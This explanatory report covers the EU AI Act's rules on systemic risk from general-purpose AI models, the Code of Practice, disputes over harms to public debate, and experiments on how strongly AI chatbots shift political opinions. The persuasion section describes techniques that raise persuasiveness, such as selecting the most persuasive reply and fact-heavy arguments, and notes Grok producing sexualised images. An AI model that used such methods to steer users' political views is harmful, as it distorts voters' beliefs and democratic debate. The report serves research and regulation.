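# Assessing Union-wide systemic risks from general-purpose AI: information security and public debate

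## What does EU law mean by a systemic risk, and which models can pose one?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Any company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market (a "provider" in the Act, here called a developer) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their models pose. The European Commission supervises developers through its AI Office and has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

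The EU's rules on systemic risk are about harms that reach many people across the Union at once. If a chatbot tells one voter that polling stations close at eight in the evening when they close at six, that voter may arrive too late to vote, but the election is almost unaffected. The rules are concerned with a case where a model makes the same mistake for everyone who asks, in 24 languages, during a European Parliament election, when all 27 member states vote within four days. Each voter is harmed no more than in the first case, but the mistakes all fall in the same week, products from dozens of companies repeat them because they run on the same model, and each national electoral authority sees only its own share of the complaints.

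The same mechanism works for political slant as well as plain error, according to *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position. A chat assistant selects and frames what its users read. One slanted answer changes little, but the same slant across millions of users could shift what a society believes. Röttger and colleagues consider such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from dangerous capabilities, but much more certain, and think ordinary use is almost certainly causing them already. They infer this from how widely people use the models, which does not show how large the effect is.

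### The definition, part by part

Point 65 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines systemic risk in a single sentence that contains several conditions.

A systemic risk must first be a risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A nearly certain harm that is small for each person therefore counts, as does an unlikely but enormous one. The Act gives no unit for probability or severity, so a developer has to decide how to express both for a harm like confusion among voters.

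The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models known so far. This threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that met it in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if the model itself hasn't changed. The word "specific" narrows the definition further. If a small, old model can write the same fake news article equally well, it is hard to call the harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. How strictly to read "specific" is disputed, and the answer strongly affects whether harms to public debate count as systemic risks.

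The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market. The Act refers to the market because it rests largely on the EU's treaty power over the internal market, but the harm itself need not be commercial. An impact can qualify because of the models' reach (how many people and businesses use them) or because the models have harmed, or can reasonably be expected to harm, people's safety or fundamental rights, public health or security, or society as a whole. Since foreseeable effects are enough, a risk can qualify before any harm occurs. A wave of attacks on hospital computers would come under safety and public security. Damage to public debate has to fit under fundamental rights (the EU's Charter protects the freedom to receive information and the right to vote in European elections) or under society as a whole, which is the broadest and vaguest category.

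Last, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build the model into search engines, news apps or office software, to the people who use those products. A flaw in the model carries over into each product built on it unless a company along the way catches it. A bug that one company introduced in its own app would not spread like this, even if the app gave voters the same wrong closing time.

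Recital 110 of the Act gives examples. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.) The examples include:

- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and serious consequences for public health and safety;
- negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security;
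- the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

The recital also mentions offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and disinformation that threatens democratic values. Its list is open to additions. It also states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", a line that Röttger and colleagues rely on. This does not quite match Article 3(65), which ties the risk to capabilities first and treats reach as only one way a model can have an impact.

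### Information security and information integrity

Harms to information fall into two easily confused kinds, harms to security and harms to integrity. Information security is the protection of data and computer systems against theft, alteration and disruption. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and lock its files attacks information security. Information integrity is the accuracy, reliability and traceability of the information available to the public. A campaign that uses a model to write ten thousand comments from invented citizens damages information integrity, even if it breaches no computer system.

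A single event can harm both security and information integrity. If an intruder changes the polling date on an electoral commission's website, security has failed. If chat assistants then repeat the wrong date, information integrity suffers too. A developer still needs to assess the two separately because the evidence is so different. Security teams can count intrusions, vulnerabilities and hours of downtime, but nobody keeps a comparable record of changes in people's opinions. Even people who agree on all the facts may disagree about whether a given change was persuasion or distortion.

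### How a model comes under the rules

To pose a systemic risk under EU law, a model must first be a general-purpose AI model. Under Article 3(63), this means it must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be able to be built into other products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union by any means, including a download, a cloud service, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). This also applies to companies based outside the EU. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market if the company needs the model for processes essential to a service it supplies to others, or if the use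 affects the rights of people in the Union.

*Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Lawmakers attached a numerical shortcut to the capability route. If training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Developers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text, and then multiplying by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

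6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24,

which is just under the line. The count does not stop at the main training run, however. Under *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's text, it also covers computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data. If those took another 2 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply.

Training computation is a convenient proxy for a model's capabilities because a developer knows the size of a training run before it starts, whereas capabilities become clear only through testing, and some only after release. But it can be wrong in both directions. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, so a capable model can fall below the threshold, though it would still qualify if benchmarks showed high-impact capabilities. A large model from 2024 stays above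 the threshold even if newer models are far more capable.

Lawmakers expected this, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the compute threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many other parts of the Act that month but did not change the threshold, the definition of systemic risk or the duties in Article 55.

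A developer can contest the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers without a notification.

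Designation on grounds other than the threshold starts with the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
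- its results on benchmarks, together with its autonomy, scalability and access to tools;
- its impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- the number of registered end-users.

The European Commission writes that autonomy and tool use can be decisive in whether a model poses a systemic risk, in its answers on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.

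Under the annex, the Commission must presume that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The annex gives no figure for end-users. Crossing the 10,000-user threshold has much less legal effect than crossing the training-compute threshold of 10^25, because it settles only one of seven criteria and the model comes under the rules only if the Commission then decides to designate it. A popular model that lags behind the best ones can realistically come under the rules only through designation. The number of business users is also a crude measure of influence on the public, since a national broadcaster and a two-person accountancy firm each count as one. Röttger and colleagues propose instead that developers above certain thresholds report how many people use a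 model each month.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons to offer.

### What the developer then has to do

Article 55 imposes four duties, which the European Commission summarises in its questions and answers. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" that stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. This last duty is separate from what the model does to other people's systems.

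The phrase "at Union level" sets the scale of the assessment, so a developer that tests for harms to public debate only in English will have trouble showing that it has met the duty. Incident reports will probably catch security harms better than harms to debate, because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition easily covers an attack on a power grid, but it hardly covers a slow shift in what voters believe.

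The Act leaves the method largely open. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary EU code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies one in its Safety and Security chapter. The sequence, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through commitment by commitment, is as follows:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory for every signatory: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control over the model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The developer also looks for others and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
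2. Analyse each risk, using outside evidence, tests of the model, and an estimate of probability and severity.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, against levels set in advance and with a safety margin.
4. Mitigate, and go through the assessment again if the risk was unacceptable.
5. Report the whole exercise to the AI Office before release, and update the report as things change.

### Who signed the Code, and what signing is worth

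In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier list from the Commission had 28 names. Eight signatories have since left the list and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined it, but the large developers are the same.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would. That chapter covers systemic risk, so xAI has made the same commitments on this subject as the full signatories. Meta refused to sign. In Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the Act. Meta was still missing from the list of signatories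 in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Signing the Code does not give a developer a "presumption of conformity", although some commentators say it does. In EU product law, that presumption means the authorities must treat a company that meets the relevant standard as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is published, but only harmonised standards bring the presumption. Article 55 applies the same arrangement to models with systemic risk. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In July 2026, recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus settled the question by stating that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same regulation removed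 the Commission's power to approve such codes by a binding act, but the Commission still assesses whether they are adequate and publishes the result.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have found this Code adequate. A signatory can therefore show compliance by following it, with less paperwork than a company that has to devise its own method. The signatory may still have overlooked a systemic risk, and the AI Office can tell it so. Meta and the other non-signatories have the same duties under Article 55, but must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means.

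## Which harms to society must a developer count?

A developer that signs the Code of Practice starts its assessment by listing the systemic risks its model poses. The Code requires scenarios, tests and estimates only for the risks on this list. If a developer concludes that false answers about voting are not a systemic risk, the Code does not require it to measure them.

### Two ways onto the list

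Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets the rules for drawing up the list of risks a developer must count. Four compulsory risks are on the list automatically, and the developer must identify the rest.

Of these four, cyber offence and harmful manipulation concern information most directly. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities. Harmful manipulation means helping someone carry out a plan to distort how large numbers of people or a few important decision-makers think and act. Such a plan can use persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the description specifically mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot detect. A developer has to assess all four risks, even any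 that it is sure its model does not pose.

Any other harm counts only if the developer concludes that it is a systemic risk. The developer first compiles the risks that could come from its model and could be systemic, under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

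An assistant that gives voters the wrong closing time for polling stations involves both democratic processes and false content. Both are among the examples that developers "will draw upon" when they compile their risks, along with freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and concentration of power. Developers must also take account of outside evidence, what they know about their own and similar models (including from monitoring after release), and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. They therefore have no excuse for overlooking the voting problem, but they can consider it and decide not to count it.

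To stay on the list, a risk needs three essential characteristics, which Samwald and colleagues took over from the Act's definition. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Appendix 1.2 adds six contributing characteristics, which strengthen the case for a risk:

- it grows with the model's capabilities, or appears only in the most capable models;
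- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks;
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- a small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A covert election campaign has most of the six characteristics listed in the appendix. A handful of operators can run it, it can peak in the last days before a vote, and courts seldom annul an election afterwards. A gradual shift in what an assistant's users believe has fewer of them, because although it depends heavily on reach and may be hard to undo, it is slow and can happen without an attacker. The appendix doesn't weight the characteristics, so two developers could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

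Appendix 1.3 then lists possible sources of risk. Some are capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Others are propensities, or what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. These include "hallucination" (producing plausible but false information), obscuring where information came from, and discriminatory bias. The list does not include political slant, but it is open to additions. The remaining sources concern the model's release and surroundings, namely how easily attackers can remove its guardrails, how vulnerable the social environment is, and how many businesses and people use it, including through another company's product.

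Hallucination and wide use are thus both recognised sources of systemic risk. A risk that comes from them is still excluded if it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and whether a developer must count harms to public debate depends almost entirely on how one reads that phrase.

### Three readings of "specific"

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes three readings, here called the category, level and presence readings.

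Under the category reading, a whole type of risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced models. Disinformation, cyberattacks and discrimination would not count, because people can use older models for all three. This reading would exclude many of the risks that the Act seems meant to cover, arguably including some of the four that every signatory must assess.

Under the level reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if it is significantly higher for them than for less advanced ones. The Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, so the comparison must cover both. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, the part that the newer capabilities add.

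As an invented example, suppose that an older model carries a 2% chance each year of an attack that costs €500 million, and that the newest model raises the chance to 6%. The expected damage rises from €10 million to €30 million a year, so the risk counts. Now suppose that a slanted assistant does the equivalent of €100 million of damage a year, whether it runs on the old model or the new one. This damage is more than three times as large, but the risk does not count because the newest model adds nothing to it. Hacker and colleagues accept that a risk roughly equal in both kinds of model is not systemic under the Act, however high it is.

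The presence reading is the broadest. A capability qualifies if the most advanced models have it, even if other models have it too. Writing fluent text would qualify, and so would the associated risks of hallucination and large-scale discrimination.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. It fits the Act's definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with model capabilities and are therefore a matter of degree. They point out, against the presence reading, that the Code lists rather specialised capabilities, such as cyber offence, and that the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities exclude generic ones. Article 51 also measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training computation, which would make little sense if every competent text generator had them.

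The argument from the Code is the weakest of these. The Code's list of capabilities also includes anything that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", as well as using tools and handling several kinds of media, which many ordinary models can do. Recital 110 gives only partial support because, according to the same sentence, systemic risks increase with reach. The argument from Article 51 is much harder to rebut.

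A developer that adopts the level reading must still decide what to compare its model with. It could choose a rival's model from last month, the best model that anyone can download, or its own model from two years ago, and this choice may change which risks count. As cheap models improve, the gap between them and the best ones can shrink, and a risk can then stop counting even as the harm grows.

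Hacker and colleagues want lawmakers to define systemic risk by the harm, and to state separately and openly which models the duties cover, using thresholds such as training computation, release date or company size. The Act treats these as one question. Such thresholds may be justified, for example to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement, but not on the grounds that older models are harmless. Hacker and colleagues note that apps that turn photographs of real people into sexual images have done severe harm with image models that were far from the frontier.

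### Harm to a market, and harm from several models at once

A similar objection applies to the condition about the Union market. Discrimination violates human dignity, and invented stories about a politician damage democratic debate, but neither necessarily affects prices or sales. If "market" means commerce, much of this harm falls outside the definition.

Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader meaning. They argue that the EU's internal market is a legal construction and that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it, so serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because Article 3(65) treats effects on rights as a cause of market impact, and someone still has to show that impact.

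They also compare the AI Act with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. Both laws rest on the same treaty article, but the DSA covers effects on civic discourse and elections without any market condition. The article can therefore hardly have forced lawmakers to include such a condition in the AI Act.

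A further criticism is that the Act looks at models one at a time. Hacker and colleagues describe four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

1. **Single model.** Many products depend on one model and inherit the same fault.
2. **Several models.** Models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs, or because the models interact.
3. **Model and platform.** A large platform spreads what a model produces, and its recommendation system amplifies it.
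4. **Model and institution.** Police forces, banks or public authorities build a model into their decisions, and its biases become part of how they work.

When thirty news apps repeat a false rumour about a candidate because they all use one developer's model, that developer can find the fault and correct it in every app. But if five developers' models repeat the rumour because they all learned from the same websites, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little. The Code lists interactions with other AI models as a source of risk, but each signatory assesses only the risks that stem from its own model.

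The platform level also raises the question of which law applies. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images on the social network X, the Commission opened its investigation under the DSA (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### When wide use is itself the danger

Röttger and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, start from the harms that the level reading tends to exclude. They focus on risks that exist only because many people use a particular model. Their main concern is bias. They give the example of an assistant that argues against regulating AI whenever somebody raises the subject. Other assistants might reinforce gender stereotypes when they help with stories, treat American customs as the norm, or mislead people about climate change.

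Any reasonably capable model can change users' minds through slanted answers. If a slant changes the mind of one user in a thousand (an invented rate), an assistant with 4,000 users changes four minds and one with 40 million changes 40,000. This can happen without anyone misusing the model, so a search for malicious users will not detect it. Röttger and colleagues add that attack-style testing and the protection of model files against theft, both central to the Code, do little against such risks.

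Their proposed measure of reach is the number of people who interact directly with a model. Each company that offers a model, whether or not it developed it, would report three figures every month:

- registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests;
- internet addresses that did the same without registration;
- customers who did so through an API.

The authority would add up the figures for each model. A single API customer may be a newspaper with a million readers, so it would have to report its own users too. Röttger and colleagues leave the exact thresholds open until the first reports arrive. They expect that the duty to report will begin at thousands of users, and that a model's reach will affect its classification only at millions.

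They reject easier substitutes such as download counts and search trends, which show how popular a model is but not how many people in the EU use it in a given month. They also reject surveys, because people know that they use ChatGPT but often don't know which model answers them.

The definition leaves out indirect exposure, such as reading an article without knowing that a model wrote it. Röttger and colleagues argue that including it would put almost every internet user within reach of every major model. Leaving it out is sensible when assessing a slanted assistant, but it makes the measure useless for a covert campaign, because an operator who floods a social network from one account counts as a single user, however many voters read the posts.

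Röttger and colleagues do not expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe, and they admit that a reach criterion has drawbacks. It would cover more companies, it could provoke governments that regard bias as a political matter, and the AI Office would need staff who understand social effects as well as dangerous capabilities.

Another limit of the criterion is that it would help decide which models come under the rules, but not which risks their developers must assess. The Commission could designate a model because 40 million people use it, yet the developer could leave the effects of that use off its list of risks by arguing that they are not specific to high-impact capabilities. Röttger and colleagues think the Code's duties are general enough to cover tests for bias, but they do not claim that the Code requires such tests.

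### The dispute over fundamental rights

The Code's drafters and the lawmakers who wrote the Act disagreed about this gap in March 2025. The drafters had presented their third draft on 11 March and given the roughly 1,000 participants until 30 March to comment, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

Earlier drafts of the Code of Practice had also sorted risks into two groups. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the third draft changed the lower group from "additional" to "optional" and moved discrimination into it from the compulsory list. Risks to freedom of expression and to democratic processes were also optional. CDT, a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the compulsory list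 included neither harmful bias nor threats to privacy, although Recital 110 explicitly mentions both.

People who had negotiated the Act then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, saying they had never meant to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The letter came from Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, six other current or former members of the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council.

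Their legal argument was that the drafters had confused two steps. A model comes under the rules because of its capabilities or reach. Once it does, its developer must assess all the systemic risks, including those to rights and democracy, without any further test of how significant they are. They added that a voluntary code cannot narrow a law the legislature has passed, and that Virkkunen should reject any code that would do so.

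The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators intended but weaker evidence of what they enacted, because it does not address the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which a court would begin with.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Act in Parliament, used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to show what the third draft of the Code would leave out. Based on its developer's statements, R1 had used too little computation to reach the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because it had many users. If DeepSeek had then signed the Code on the draft's terms, it would not have had to address R1's bias or its tendency to spread disinformation.

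5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter with 15 other signatories, also sets out three arguments for the short list and answers them. The first was that companies could comply more easily with a code that resembled their existing safety frameworks. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to cover human rights, so a code modelled on them would have the same omission. The second was that harms to rights arise more clearly in finished products, so the companies that make the products should deal with them. The signatories replied that the Act gives model developers their own duties, whatever duties others have. The third was the argument about high-impact capabilities, which the signatories answered largely by relying on the lawmakers' letter.

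The argument about products is somewhat persuasive for a recruitment tool, where the employer decides how to use the scores. It is much less persuasive for a chat assistant, because the developer often supplies both the model and the product. It also fails when thirty products inherit a slant from one model, because none of the thirty companies can retrain that model.

The chairs gave their own reasons in a statement when the final Code came out in July 2025, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site. They wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies because they regard risks specific to frontier capabilities as the core of the legal definition. They expected hundreds of models to pass the computation threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

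A short list is also more practical. Each listed risk requires scenarios, tests by qualified staff and, as a rule, outside evaluators. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that lists thirty risks might well assess all of them badly.

Some critics thought that even four risks were too many. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, argued in *EU AI Act* (2025) that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure and reduce. It saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in misinformation on platforms, and complained that the third draft left developers to define both "harmful" and "manipulation". It also said that small developers could never prove they had done enough. The final Code describes harmful manipulation in three sentences, but still does not distinguish persuasion from distortion.

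The final text gave the critics part of what they wanted. It left fundamental rights off the compulsory list, but signatories must now draw on them when they compile their risks, whereas the third draft had offered them only for "potential consideration". Developers still largely reach their own conclusions about these risks. Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether developers and the AI Office will in practice look much beyond the four specified risks.

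The Commission has since gone a little further by listing "threats to fundamental rights", alongside the four specified risks, as examples of the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address. It gave these examples in a statement on the Friday before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, which The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reported, and kept them in the updated version, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A press statement does not amend the Act or the Code. But signatories have to take account of relevant information that the AI Office makes public, and a developer that leaves rights off its list should expect the Office to ask why.

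### Four cases

The definitions give quite different results for four harms that a developer might consider.

| Harm | On the compulsory list? | Specific on the level reading? | Does the number of users track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert election campaign | Yes, as harmful manipulation | If newer models make campaigns cheaper or more effective | No |
| Cyberattack that an older model could also support | Yes, as part of cyber offence | No | No |
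| False news summaries | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Politically slanted assistant | Arguably, if someone planned the slant | If newer models persuade better | Yes |

A covert campaign is the easiest harm to classify, because somebody plans it, aims it at a large population and hides who is behind it. The developer must assess the risk even if it believes that older models would serve the campaign equally well. That belief may still affect the result, because it concerns how much risk the new model adds.

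In **the cyberattack** example, a criminal wants an email in good Romanian that tricks a hospital employee into revealing a password. An older model could write it, so this harm would not be systemic on the level reading. But cyber offence is on the compulsory list, so the developer must still assess it as a whole. The email will probably carry little weight in that assessment, because the Code's description emphasises attacks that become significantly easier or more damaging.

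The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks than an older "safe reference model" and nothing else suggests that the risk is materially greater.

False news summaries are harder to include on the list. An app that misreports a court ruling misleads its readers, but nobody planned this, so the risk has to pass the filter. A developer can then object that its newest model makes fewer such mistakes than its predecessors. This objection is strong on the level reading but not quite decisive, because readers may stop checking an assistant that is usually right, and each remaining mistake could then do more damage.

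If the summaries appear in a very large search engine, the DSA also applies. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the corresponding AI Act duties are presumed to be met for models built into such services, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this presumption only if someone assesses the model and the service together. For Bing, for example, that would mean assessing both how often the model makes errors and how search spreads them.

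The readings differ most on **the slanted assistant**. If a developer slants its model to help one party, whether by choice or under government pressure, this looks like strategic distortion aimed at a large population, which the compulsory category arguably covers. An unintended slant picked up from training data has to pass the filter, which asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. An older model may be just as slanted, in which case the slant alone is not specific to those capabilities. But the same slant could do more harm in a model that argues better or adapts its arguments to the user. A developer that wants to leave political slant off its list therefore needs evidence on how much conversations with a model can change political views, and on whether more capable models change them more.

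## How strongly can a conversation with a model change political views?

Talking for about ten minutes with a model that argues for one side of a policy question moves people's opinions by roughly 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Preferences between famous candidates move much less, by 2 or 3 points in the United States. Most of any shift fades within months. These figures come from experiments that randomly assign people to talk to the persuasive model or join a comparison group, so a difference between the groups afterwards is an effect of the conversation.

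A 10-point shift is an average, so it does not mean that a tenth of the participants changed sides. If 100 people start at 45 on a question about rent controls and finish at an average of 55, 25 of them may have moved by 40 points and the rest not at all.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, exchanged messages with the model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on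 average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking with it. A text by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the text moved opinion by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A good leaflet could therefore achieve about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

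The experiment also varied the model's size, measured by the computation used in its main training run, and its post-training, which is whatever the developer does to the model after that run. In one post-training method, a second model scored at least 12 candidate replies at every turn and sent the one it predicted would change the user's mind most. Other participants talked to a model that was instructed to use facts and evidence, or to one that had personal information about them.

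| Change | Effect without it (points) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Personalisation, which many people fear most, increased persuasiveness the least. The largest gap, 3.5 points, was between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025. The later version was more persuasive, and the two differed only in their post-training.

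These results give some support to each side of the dispute over whether a harm is "specific" to the most advanced models. With identical post-training, larger models were more persuasive. But among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of size. Selecting the best reply also raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't infer how persuasive a model is from its size alone, and someone without access to the best models can close much of the gap in persuasiveness.

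### Voters in three elections

Changing people's views of famous candidates is a harder test of persuasion than changing their views on policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) published alongside the paper in *Nature*, more than 2,300 people in the American part exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that backed either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate the model backed rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 point.

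The models mainly changed the preferences of people who had opposed the candidate. Supporters had little room to like their candidate more, but their stated likelihood of voting rose. Lin and colleagues measured a rise of 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump model and 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model.

Lin and colleagues also asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. In the United States, people who had talked with a model arguing for one candidate were 2 to 3 points more likely to name that candidate than people whose model had argued for the rival. The gap was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. These gaps overstate the effect of one model because they compare two models arguing for opposing candidates. In Canada, for example, the intention to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points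 from before the conversation to after it, compared with a gap of 8.4 points.

In Massachusetts, the effects of conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs reached double digits on the 0 to 100 scale. Voters had probably thought much less about that measure than about Trump. If so, this kind of persuasion would change views on a local referendum or a technical EU directive more easily than views on a presidential race. Poland is the only EU country in these large experiments, so a developer has little direct evidence for an assessment "at Union level".

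### Models against human persuaders

The risk a model adds depends on how it compares with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with five groups of human persuaders. All argued in writing about the same ten British policy questions. The experts could win prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them a strong reason to try hard, and the debaters could choose the questions and prepare for weeks.

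The models moved opinion about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. By the same measure, ordinary people recruited online moved it 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after eight hours of coaching, in which they could study what the model would have written in their place.

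The models' advantage came from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' pace and length, the models did only as well as the coached debaters. The set-up favoured the models somewhat, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text. A campaign worker with ready-made answers might close part of the gap.

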